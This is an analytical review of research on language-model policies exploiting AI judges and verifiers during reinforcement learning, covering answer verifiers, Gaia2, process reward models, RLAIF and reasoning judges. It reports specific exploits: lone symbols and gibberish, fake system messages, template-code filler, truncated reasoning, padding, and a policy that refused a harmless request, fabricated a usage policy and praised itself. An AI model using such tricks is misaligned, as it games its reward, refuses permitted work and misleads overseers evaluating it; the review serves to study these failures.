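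General-Verifier's good record here is surprising, because all five policies that Li and colleagues trained against it collapsed. Those policies were much smaller, and no rule ran before the judge to guarantee a reward for each plainly correct answer. Both differences meant the policies had less reward to lose by giving up on the problems. Nobody has tested which difference mattered.

### Why the policy exploited one version and not the other

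Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the untuned verifier. This is hard to believe, since the same policy exploited the tuned version by writing a single character, "{", which takes no skill.

The acceptance rates suggest a simpler explanation. Lyu and colleagues later tested both verifiers on "{" and found that the tuned one accepted it on 63% of problems and the untuned one on 13%. In a healthy run on DeepScaleR, the policy was rewarded for a little over half of its answers around iteration 450. A policy that switched to always writing "{" would therefore earn slightly more reward with the tuned verifier but lose most of its reward with the untuned one.

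This comparison is crude because GRPO compares answers to the same problem. On a problem that the policy never solves, even a 13% chance of a reward is better than none, so "{" could still spread from the hardest problems under the untuned verifier, though the risk was lower. Lyu and colleagues trained seeded policies against each verifier in three runs, and the policies exploited the tuned verifier in all three and the untuned verifier in one.

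Fine-tuning may not be the only reason the tuned verifier was vulnerable to "{", because the two verifiers also used different prompts. Both were given the reference answer and the policy's answer, but only the tuned one was also given the original question, which Huang and colleagues added to provide more context. Zhao and colleagues had found that a large judge made far fewer errors on mathematics without the question, so the prompt could account for part of the vulnerability. The three-seed test used the same two prompts, so it can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of fine-tuning.

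Running the tuned verifier without the question, or the untuned verifier with it, would separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, it is safest to say that the changes together raised accuracy on ordinary answers and greatly increased the reward for one worthless answer.

### Thirteen patterns tried by hand

After the runs, Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers directly. They wrote examples of 13 kinds of bad answer, including a fake system message, a claim that an advanced algorithm has confirmed the answer, and the words "Final Decision: Yes". For each of 471 DeepScaleR problems, they picked one example of each kind at random and recorded whether each verifier accepted it.

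The researchers took only two of the 13 kinds, lone symbols and random characters, from the policy's behavior in training. They devised the rest to broaden the test.

The table gives the acceptance rates, in percent, for the four verifiers that also served in training runs.

| Verifier | All 13 kinds | Lone symbols | Random characters | Did a policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 1.5B | 12.3 | 23.6 | 20.8 | No (one run) |
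| Tuned, 1.5B | 18.8 | 29.5 | 10.6 | Yes (three runs) |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 7.7 | 5.9 | 18.1 | No (three runs) |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | No (one run) |

The policy exploited the verifier with the worst average on the probes, so the probes were of some use. But they would have been a poor basis for predicting how the untuned verifier would behave, since it accepted almost a quarter of the lone symbols and yet the policy did not exploit it during training.

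Averaging hides part of the difference between the verifiers. The "lone symbols" category pools six characters: a full stop, a comma, two braces, a hyphen and an asterisk. The verifiers' averages for the category are similar, at 23.6% and 29.5%, but their rates for "{" are about fifty percentage points apart. A policy needs only one string that works, and a category's average can be very different from the rate for its most effective string.

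The policy's use of random characters is more puzzling. Fine-tuning roughly halved the rate at which the verifier accepted them, from 20.8% to 10.6%, but the policy still used gibberish against the tuned version. At 10.6%, gibberish would earn far less reward than real attempts at a solution on most problems. The verifier may have accepted the policy's own gibberish more often than the researchers' random strings, since training would have reinforced whatever kind of gibberish was rewarded. The probes used fresh random strings and would have missed this.

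Huang and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that all verifiers that write out their reasoning are highly vulnerable. Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of only 1.2% of the bad answers, and the other general-purpose models with at least 14 billion parameters accepted between 1.6% and 2.6%. However, some kinds of bad answer still fooled models more often. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of the answers that claimed to be correct and offered an empty justification. Models specialized in mathematics did worse than general ones of the same size, and the 72-billion-parameter version accepted an average of 12.0% of the bad answers.

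The result for Qwen2.5-72B looks inconsistent with that of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the same model accepted about two-thirds of their empty answers. The two studies used different strings, but the prompt is probably the main reason for the difference. Huang and colleagues generally left the question out of the prompt when they tested models they had not tuned, and the same change had nearly eliminated this model's false positives on MATH for Zhao and colleagues. The low rates therefore don't show that a large general model is a safe judge, because they may not hold when the prompt includes the question.

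The verifiers in the training runs had at most three billion parameters, so the exploitation that Huang and colleagues observed is evidence about small verifiers. Small verifiers are attractive because a developer has to run them on an enormous number of answers, and the untuned verifier added about a quarter to the training time. Greater size alone would not have removed the problem, though, since the judge that accepted "Thought process:" had 72 billion parameters.

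### A verifier that gives only a verdict

xVerify, a family of models that other researchers had fine-tuned to compare answers, was the clear exception in the probes. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues call such verifiers discriminative, and call those that write out their reasoning generative. On average, the half-billion-parameter version of xVerify accepted 0.1% of the bad answers, and the three-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4%.

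They then used the larger version in the hybrid for a new run on DeepScaleR. The run continued to at least step 550, well past the first 450 iterations, in which the tuned verifier had also looked fine. At the seven checkpoints they report, the training reward never exceeded GPT-4o's score by more than 0.004. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550, higher than at the best checkpoint of any other DeepScaleR run. This rise also makes it implausible that the policy was fooling both xVerify and GPT-4o.

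Huang and colleagues propose two reasons why xVerify resists exploitation. The first is that a generative verifier writes a long text before it decides, and a misleading answer can steer that text toward the wrong conclusion, as happened with the verifier that accepted random characters. They also think that training a model only to separate right from wrong answers teaches it to ignore superficial features, whereas a model trained to write whole explanations may pick up irrelevant cues.

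Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments don't isolate either one. The lack of written reasoning can't be enough on its own, because the judges Zhao and colleagues tested also had to answer with a single word, and several accepted "Thought process:" most of the time. Fine-tuning on graded answers can also make a large difference without a change in format, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B in the same tests.

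There is better evidence that written reasoning can make a judge worse. Qwen2.5-7B accepted far more empty answers to grade-school arithmetic problems when Zhao and colleagues let it reason and vote. But General-Verifier also reasons before it decides, and no policy exploited it in its three runs here.

Huang and colleagues advise developers who need a model-based verifier to prefer a discriminative one. This is sensible for mathematics with short answers, and xVerify did far better on their probes than any other small verifier they tested. But only one training run directly supports the advice, and xVerify differs from the exploited verifier in training data and size as well as in not writing out its reasoning.

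## Judges that score reasoning steps and tool calls

The judges described so far compared a policy's answer with a reference. Developers sometimes also use judges that score the steps of a solution or the actions of an agent (a policy that operates software tools). In the published runs, these judges were often no harder to exploit, even though a policy needed more than one lucky verdict. This was partly because the policy controls how many steps there are to judge.

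### The Gaia2 verifier

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment from Meta in which an agent operates a simulated smartphone with twelve apps. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "reply to this email with this text". It can make any number of calls that only look things up. The verifier checks the calls that change something, including messages to the user.

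For each task, human annotators wrote down the shortest sequence of state-changing actions that completes it. The verifier first checks that the agent used each tool as often as the reference sequence does. It then tries to match every reference action with one of the agent's, and the agent fails the task if any match fails. Arguments with only one right value, such as the ID of the email to answer, must match exactly. For free text, a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) receives the user's task and both versions and decides whether the versions are equivalent. The verifier also checks the order of dependent actions and, where the task sets a delay, the timing.

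On most tasks, an agent has to get several things exactly right before a lenient language model judge can raise its reward. Search tasks are an exception. A question like "Which city do most of my friends live in?" may take dozens of lookups, but it needs only one state-changing action, the message that contains the answer. The exact checks have almost nothing to compare, so the reward depends on the language model's verdict on that message.

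When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a training reward, the policy exploited it on exactly these tasks. It learned to fill the message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted them. In the paper's example, the user asks which contact appears in the most calendar events, but the message never names one. It begins as if to give the result, then turns into nested template code, the kind a program fills in to build a web page, and ends with a long run of closing markers.

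This was a natural run, but it is weak evidence about judges that score reasoning steps and tool calls, because on search tasks the verifier worked much like an ordinary answer judge. The exact checks may well have protected the other tasks from exploits.

The researchers repaired the verifier by adding a second language-model check, which examines the style of the text and works the same way for every task. They report that this dealt with the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but they give no numbers for either claim. The paper also doesn't name the policy or report the number of seeds, how often the exploit occurred, when it began, or how long the follow-up runs lasted. The length of those runs matters because a policy trained only briefly against the repaired verifier would have had little chance to find another exploit.

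Froger and colleagues validated the verifier on 450 recorded attempts that people had labeled as successes or failures. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were real successes. A language model that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt scored 72% and 53% on the same measures. However, the attempts came from ordinary agents running on various models, which had no reason to answer in template code. The researchers also altered reference actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, but they concede that such tests catch only anticipated behavior.

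### A judge that scores every turn

Gupta and Joshi write that training studies of agentic verification do not yet exist. That was nearly true when they finished their search in September 2026, apart from Gaia2's short account. In October, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) reported a fuller case in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, where they trained a nine-billion-parameter policy to edit film trailers.

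Depending on the task, the agent selects shots, puts them in order, trims them, or finishes the sound and transitions. Before training, it took between 15 and 87 turns on average. Each finished edit received an outcome score. A separate judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn after seeing the history and the tool's response. The training software combined the two:

advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

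Both advantages compare an attempt with other attempts at the same task, and λ was 0.5. During training, the process score kept rising while the outcome score and the share of completed tasks fell. The policy reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Inspecting the footage again can look like good practice when a judge scores that turn alone, which is probably why the redundant calls were rewarded.

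After 50 updates, this policy scored lower on three of the four kinds of task than a policy trained on outcomes alone. A fixed program computes the outcome score for two of those three, so a second judge's quirks can't explain the whole drop. The outcome score fell even though it was part of the policy's reward, which also means it isn't a strictly independent check.

The turn-level judge was still useful early in training. Zhao, Cao and Hu trained another policy with λ at 0.5 for 20 updates, then reduced it to zero over the next ten. This policy had the best overall score, 0.447 compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone, and beat the fixed-weight policy on all four kinds of task. Most of its advantage over outcome-only training came from the longest tasks, where a single score at the end gives the policy little guidance.

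### Adding up the scores of reasoning steps

Process reward models score reasoning steps, and the policy's incentive depends heavily on how the training software combines those scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human labels and used the usual method of combining its scores, which adds each step's score to those of all later steps. Training collapsed almost immediately. The policy learned to write out thoughts about the problem without ever solving it.

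One wrong answer from the paper's training shows how this happens. The paper's listed credits imply scores of about 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99 for the three thinking steps, and 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32 for the six solving steps. These add up to 2.54, so the update makes the opening step much more likely even though the answer is wrong. If the policy had stopped after the thinking steps, it would have earned more, 2.71.

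Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. In the simplest form of their method, each reasoning step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In the example, the first seven steps would all get −0.70. Policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained with rule-based rewards, and needed 30% as many training steps. Adding rule-based rewards on a tenth of the problems improved the results further.

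Using the minimum step score as the reward removes the incentive to add more high-scoring steps, but it still rewards stopping early, because a policy can always avoid a bad step by not attempting it. The same answer cut off after the thinking would have a minimum of 0.75 instead of −0.70.

Cheng and colleagues also saw policies that put everything into one step and policies that wrote no steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes both outcomes in Qwen2.5-7B trained on process rewards alone. With a supervised reward model, the policy eventually wrote empty or nonsensical answers, much like those that some answer judges accept. With a reward model trained without step labels, exploitation came much later, and the policy wrote a single long step containing a full solution. It's debatable whether the second pattern is an exploit in this report's sense, since a correct solution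 without step breaks is still correct.

### A fall from 71 to 31 that was not a fall

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used GRPO to train policies on MATH, a set of high-school math problems. The reward was either rule-based or the product of the step scores from a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table gives each policy's accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

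| Policy | Training problems | Rule as reward | Process reward model as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | All of MATH | 71.11 | 31.16 |
| 1.5B | Only the hard problems in MATH | 49.43 | 64.52 |
| 7B | All of MATH | 92.33 | 92.00 |

The two accuracies in Gupta and Joshi's first row, 71.11 and 31.16, come from separately trained policies, although the arrow between them suggests a drop during training. The comparison still shows that the process reward model was a far worse reward than the rule in that setting, and the gap was similar on MATH problems (39.8% and 14.2%).

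Agrawal and colleagues plot a process reward that climbs while the rule's reward stays flat. This doesn't settle whether the policy found an exploit or just trained badly, because they measured it on the hard problems, where the rule's reward stayed near zero under every method. A comparison with a second process reward model is more convincing. On problems that the policy got right less than 2% of the time, the model used in training gave it an average score of 0.51, and the second model gave it 0.03. A policy trained with their own method was right about as rarely, but the same two models gave it 0.20 and 0.14. The first policy had evidently learned something specific to its own judge.

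Its wrong but highly scored answers were longer than its other wrong answers, had more steps and overused certain stock words. The extra steps are a little odd, because multiplying scores below 1 should penalize each one. Perhaps these steps were so safe that they scored close to 1 and barely lowered the overall score.

The other rows suggest that the judge was not the only cause. The 7B policy was hardly harmed, but it differed from the 1.5B policy in more than size. The researchers updated all the parameters of the 1.5B policy but only a small set of added parameters in the 7B policy, which may have limited how far the 7B policy could drift. On the hard problems, the process reward model was a better reward than the rule, probably because the rule almost never had a correct answer to reward.

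In the proposed remedy, a rule sets the reward whenever at least one of the eight sampled answers is correct and at least one is wrong, and the process reward model is used only when all eight are wrong. With this restriction, the 1.5B policy trained on the product of step scores reached 71.00% on GSM8K. The process reward model still had plenty of influence, since about 46% of the MATH problems earned no reward before training. It seems to do most of its damage on problems where the policy could have learned from a correct answer, though nobody has tested this directly.

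### A judge that resisted one attack and failed in training

The same process reward model failed more completely in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same 1.5B policy with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems. The reward was the score of the worst reasoning step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

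The reward model's developers had trained it to find the first wrong step, and that sentence contains no mathematical error. The policy had very little to lose by giving up, because a model of this size can solve almost no AIME problems.

Before this run, Tiwari and colleagues had attacked the reward model directly with a gradient-based method, which uses a model's internal parameters to calculate which inserted tokens would raise its score the most. For eight flawed solutions, they searched for up to 100 tokens to insert between the question and the solution. On Skywork-1.5B, a smaller process reward model, tokens placed at the end raised the score from 0.24 to 0.95 and worked nearly as well on new problems. On the Qwen model, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

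The attack could only add tokens to a flawed solution, and because the worst step sets the score, the flaw kept the score low. During training, the policy could also leave out the solution altogether. So a judge can be robust to anything added to a bad answer and still give a full score to an answer that contains no solution.

The attack result also offers limited reassurance, because the search for high scores ended lower than it started, and a better search might have succeeded. The researchers tested the Qwen model on only eight solutions, plus eight more to see whether the tokens transferred.

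### The rephrasing test

A policy trained with Skywork-1.5B as the reward found a subtler exploit. It kept writing elaborate solutions, and its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy on the training problems never passed about 4%. Accuracy had so little room to fall that we can't tell from its flat curve what the policy had learned.

Tiwari and colleagues therefore rephrased the policy's solutions, changing the words and sentence structure but keeping the mathematical operations and results. GPT-4o checked that the two versions were equivalent. The score should stay the same if the reward model responds only to the reasoning, and drop if it responds to particular wording that the policy has picked up.

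On problems from the 2025 competition, which the policy had not seen in training, the average scores were:

- 0.246 for the untrained policy
- 0.641 for the trained policy
- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rephrasing

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Rephrasing normally has a much smaller effect. When the researchers rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores of a larger Skywork model changed by only 0.02 on average. That model's scores had seemed to depend very little on style, so a test on ordinary solutions would not have predicted what happened in training.

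The policy still got nearly everything wrong, so most of the 57% that survived rephrasing must also have been reward for wrong solutions. Some exploits, such as a confident structure or a long chain of plausible but irrelevant steps, don't depend on wording, and a faithful rephrasing would preserve them. The test also has no control in which the untrained policy's solutions are rephrased. If rephrasing lowers the score of any weak model's solution, the share that training added is smaller than 43%. The 43% figure comes from only one policy and one small reward model. The Qwen run has no comparable figure because its policy had no solutions left to rephrase.

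## Training on AI preferences: boilerplate, length and answers that fool a second judge

Some tasks, such as writing a good story or politely turning down a harmful request, have no reference answer and no chain of reasoning to check. Developers who train models on these tasks have to rely on judgments of which answers are better. In RLAIF, another language model makes those judgments.

Developers have reported bad habits in policies trained on AI preferences since the method was new. Most are fairly mild, such as stock phrases and padding, and it is often unclear whether they count as exploits. In a controlled experiment from 2026, however, some policies learned the far worse habit of refusing harmless requests, and the much larger model used as an independent check gave them high scores for it.

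### Stock reassurance

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant with human labels for helpfulness and a language model's labels for harmlessness. For each harmlessness label, the model received a conversation, two possible replies, and one of 16 written principles, such as to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigned to the two replies became the label. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these labels with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on both, and used its score as the reward.

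"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that too much training could make the policy overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, or lead it to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to such prompts. In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The policy answers no, explains why, and then assures the user that they are "valued and worthy exactly as you are".

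The wording of the principles probably explains the reassurance. A warm sentence makes almost any reply look more like something a polite and friendly person would write, and the policy can add one whatever the question, as with "Thought process:". The reply would still be a good answer without its last few sentences, so the reassurance is at most a mild exploit and perhaps only a tiresome habit. Bai and colleagues don't report how often the phrases appeared or how humans rated the replies that contained them.

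As remedies, the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory replies, and used all 16 principles so that no single wording determined the reward. They also made the labels less extreme. When the labeling model reasoned in writing before choosing, its reasoning settled on one option, and its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a limit of 40% to 60% helped more. Without a limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

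A preference model usually converts the difference between two scores into a probability with the logistic function, so a label of p corresponds to a score difference of log(p / (1 − p)). That is about 4.6 for a label of 99%, 1.4 for 80%, and 0.4 for 60%. The tighter limit could therefore work because it makes the policy gain much less from pushing a favored trait further. However, Bai and colleagues judged the effect of these changes largely by reading the policy's replies, so nobody knows how much each change contributed.

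Anthropic's earlier assistants, trained on human comparisons, had also learned boilerplate, and often answered sensitive questions with canned replies like "I can't answer that". Raters had been choosing the more harmless reply, and refusing to engage is harmless. For the 2022 comparisons, the researchers told raters to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones, and the harmlessness rating of a policy trained on the older preferences declined late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the policy was becoming increasingly evasive. The same behavior can therefore look like success or like an exploit, depending on what raters have been told to look for.

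### Longer answers

Complaints about length are more common than complaints about reassurance, and they predate AI judges. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs with a reward model trained on human preferences and found a strong correlation between an output's length and its score. The correlation doesn't prove a bias, because longer answers may be more helpful. But if length itself raises the score at all, a policy can easily increase its reward by writing longer answers.

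*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes this happening with an AI judge. The developers used a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment, for about 25,000 general prompts. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave −1, 0 or 1 for worse, similar or better. The reference was a good answer from another model rather than a known correct answer, so a padded answer could still be judged better.

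The judge preferred longer answers whether or not their reasoning was better. Before training, the developers tried to remove this bias by giving the judge examples with a wide range of lengths and quality, adding adversarial examples, and changing its architecture. These measures often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began. The developers then monitored the policy during training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. They also clipped and normalized the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores.

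The report gives no answer lengths for the tasks this judge scored, so we can't tell how much padding there was. It also gives no count of recalibrations and no comparison with a run that lacked them. Its account is still fairly credible, since developers have little reason to invent a defect in their own reward model. It is also consistent with the earlier experiments in which a judge's performance on a fixed set of answers was little guide to how reliable it would be in training.

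Growing length alone does not identify an exploit, which is why MiniMax's developers compared it with task success. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by DeepSeek-AI, another Chinese developer, describes a policy whose answers also grew steadily longer, although it was trained only with rule-based rewards. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the same training, so the extra text evidently helped. Answers can also grow long because of a breakdown unrelated to the judge. MiniMax's policy sometimes fell into endless repetition on difficult prompts, so the developers cut off any answer in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99.

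A developer can check whether longer answers to math or coding problems are more often correct. Short stories have no such measure of success, so a person or another language model has to judge whether the added paragraphs improved them. A second model may also be biased toward longer stories.

### Rising reward and falling programming scores

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1 on reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. It had no rule for scoring answers to general questions, so it trained a reward model for helpfulness on preferences from its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers to everyday questions, judging each pair four times with the order of the answers assigned at random. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear average difference and ensured that the preferred and rejected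 answers had comparable lengths overall. This left 66,000 pairs.

*DeepSeek-R1* plots a training run with this reward model in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. The developers call this reward hacking. In the final training procedure, they used the preference reward for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because they found that more steps with it could lead to hacking.

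Programming problems are a useful check because the results don't depend on a language model's preferences. But they measure a different skill from the one the reward model was scoring. The reward model's training data contained no reasoning questions, and the policy could have become more helpful on everyday questions while losing some of its ability to program. *MiniMax-M1* describes introducing general tasks gradually, partly to keep the policy from forgetting its specialized skills. If the policy in DeepSeek's plot was forgetting in this way, its rising reward may have reflected a real improvement on everyday questions.

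Human ratings of the model's everyday answers from early and late in the run, or at least some examples of what it had started to write, would help tell the difference, but the report provides neither. The plot is good evidence that optimizing this reward for too long damaged the model, but much weaker evidence that the policy had found a flaw in the judge.

DeepSeek had already tried to make its reward models harder to exploit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the preference data for the earlier model included the written reasoning that led to each reward, which the developers believed would reduce the risk of hacking in some tasks. A judge that reasons before it scores should be less likely to give a stock phrase a high score.

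### Small judges that imitate a large one

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with researchers from Meta and Yale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They compared judges that reason in writing before scoring an answer with judges that give only a score. Their independent check, which they call the gold judge, was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The design follows that of Gao and colleagues, with a large model in place of human raters.

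The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers to a broad mix of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on these scores to serve as judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. The researchers then trained them further with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 − (error)² / 81, where the error is the difference between the judge's score and the gold judge's score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error.

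Three small policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. All three could already follow instructions. The gold judge periodically scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts but did not directly reward them.

In preliminary experiments, the researchers had seen that policies tended to write outputs designed to win high scores. They therefore put markers around each answer in the judge's prompt and told the judge to look for adversarial content and treat any answer containing it as very poor. All the judges in their own experiments, including the gold judge, had this warning.

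With non-reasoning judges, every policy ended in what Liu and colleagues call severe reward hacking. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the largest did not prevent the fall. A KL penalty did not help at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy. The paper reports no repeated seeds, but the same result across four judge sizes and three policies is unlikely to be due to chance.

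When policies were trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, their scores from the gold judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, until they scored very well with both the training judge and the gold judge. Anyone who looked only at these scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

### A refusal that scored nine out of nine

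The researchers then read the outputs, and they describe those of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge in most detail. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy replied that the platform's rules prohibited writing of any kind. It then marked the end of its response but kept writing as if it were an outside reviewer, saying that the refusal was correct and well explained. Finally, it made up a usage policy that banned this specific request and repeated several times that the user had violated it.

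The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer a 9. Its reasoning was that the essay was disallowed, so refusing was right, and that the output contained nothing adversarial.

Liu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 outputs by hand and consistently found the same strategy. They also rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times, changed its structure, and added rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

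No panel of human raters scored the outputs, so their quality was not directly measured. That hardly matters for this model. An answer that ends with a stock reassurance is still intact without it, but removing the invented policy and the self-praise from this reply leaves only an unjustified refusal. A simple automatic check that only counted words could well have passed the reply, because its repetition brings it to about 350 words.

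Nobody planted the flaw or taught the policy the trick, so this is a natural run even though the setting is artificial. The model had been trained to follow instructions, so it could probably already refuse requests, and such refusals often mention a policy. The complete routine must have been extremely rare at the start, but the model did not need to produce all of it at once. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so an answer that made a 5 slightly more likely than a 4 already earned a little more. A judge that can only reply YES or NO provides fewer intermediate steps. The paper doesn't trace how the strategy developed, so this explanation is a guess, but it would fit the long slow phase before the sudden rise.

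The late onset is worrying in itself. If the researchers had stopped at step 600, they would have seen a modest and steady improvement, with no fall in the gold judge's score to make them suspicious. (They might even have had a better model, though nobody measured that independently.)

### Reasoning alone did not do it

Further runs by Liu and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that reasoning judges are more robust until a policy finds an unusually clever trick. The table shows how closely several of the fine-tuned judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and whether the gold judge's score for the policies stayed high until the end of training.

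| Judge in training | Agreement with gold judge | Did the gold judge's score stay high? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, learned to reason by imitation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, learned to reason by imitation, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | No |
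| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | No |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | No |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Partly |

A judge's agreement on ordinary answers barely predicted the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, and two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges had opposite results even though their agreement differed by less than one point.

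The judges trained only with reinforcement learning reasoned before they scored, but they had not been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and policies exploited them much as they exploited the non-reasoning judges. An untuned Qwen3-4B, which could also reason, gave policies rapidly rising rewards while their gold-judge scores showed only limited improvement. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, had been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Gold-judge scores for policies trained against it still declined, though less severely than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

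Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that supervising a judge's reasoning in detail is more valuable than supervising its scores alone. That may be true, but a judge that closely imitates the gold judge's reasoning should also make the same mistakes, so outputs that fool it in training will tend to fool the gold judge too. On this reading, the successful judges were no harder to exploit than the others. The policies would have exploited all of them, but the gold judge did not detect the exploits when the judge in training was similar enough to it.

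Both accounts predict the results in the table, but human ratings of the policies' outputs throughout the runs could distinguish between the two accounts. If careful imitation makes a judge better, people should prefer the policies trained with such a judge, at least until refusals become dominant.

### The same outputs on a public benchmark

If copying were the whole explanation, the trick should work poorly on a model that had no part in training the judge. Liu and colleagues tested this with Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. Their own setup used different questions and a different prompt, and it did not compare answers in pairs.

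On the 250 creative writing prompts, the eight-billion-parameter Llama policy had a win rate of 89.6% against the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash. That was slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and not far below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The benchmark adjusts this score for superficial features of style, and without the adjustment it was 85.6%. On the 500 harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics and use a stronger baseline, the policy scored 39.1%, still higher than the 8.2% scored by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned by Nvidia. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy, so the result depends on the policy as well as the judge.

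Liu and colleagues then trained another Llama policy with judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. Each answer's reward was the share of the other sampled answers that it beat. With the non-reasoning judge, the reward again rose while the gold judge's score fell. With the reasoning judge, the policy scored high with both that judge and the gold judge. On the benchmark, the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. For the harder prompts, the benchmark requires GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before it looks at the others, but this evidently did not keep it from being fooled.

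This policy had learned a different exploit, suited to comparisons. It added false markers to suggest that the text had ended, repeatedly praised its own answer (which also happens with rubric judges), and rewrote the user's request to include extra requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and therefore to prefer the policy's answer.

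These outputs are harder to classify than the refusals because they do respond to the user, and some of the wins may have been deserved. But the invented requirements can only help by misleading the judge about what the user wanted, so they count as an exploit even if the answer itself is decent. How much of the 90.8% they account for is unknown, but deleting them and rerunning the comparison would show it.

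The benchmark results show that inherited mistakes cannot fully explain why the tricks work, since GPT-4.1 did not supply the reasoning that the judges imitated. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the two models may share training data or habits. The benchmark also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to reproduce. They did not test whether the tricks would work equally well on a judge from another company.

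### What a second judge's approval is worth

The usual test for an exploit would have missed the refusing policies, because their score on the independent check rose along with their training reward. The check had the same weakness as the judge, and a second check with GPT-4.1 would have made the policies look even better.

A check's good record on ordinary answers offers little protection, because it doesn't show how often the check misses the same bad answers as the judge. Suppose that each wrongly approves 5% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, the check will approve only 5% of the bad answers that fool the judge, and it will expose an exploit almost at once. If they share most of their weaknesses, the check might approve 80% of those answers while still approving only 5% of bad answers overall. Training makes the policy produce more and more of the answers that fool the judge,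 so the check's usefulness depends on the 80% rate, but a test on ordinary answers measures the 5% rate.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, voting together, provided about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula gives a feeling for what that means:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, which the formula assumes is the same for every pair. Nine judges are worth two votes if ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes.

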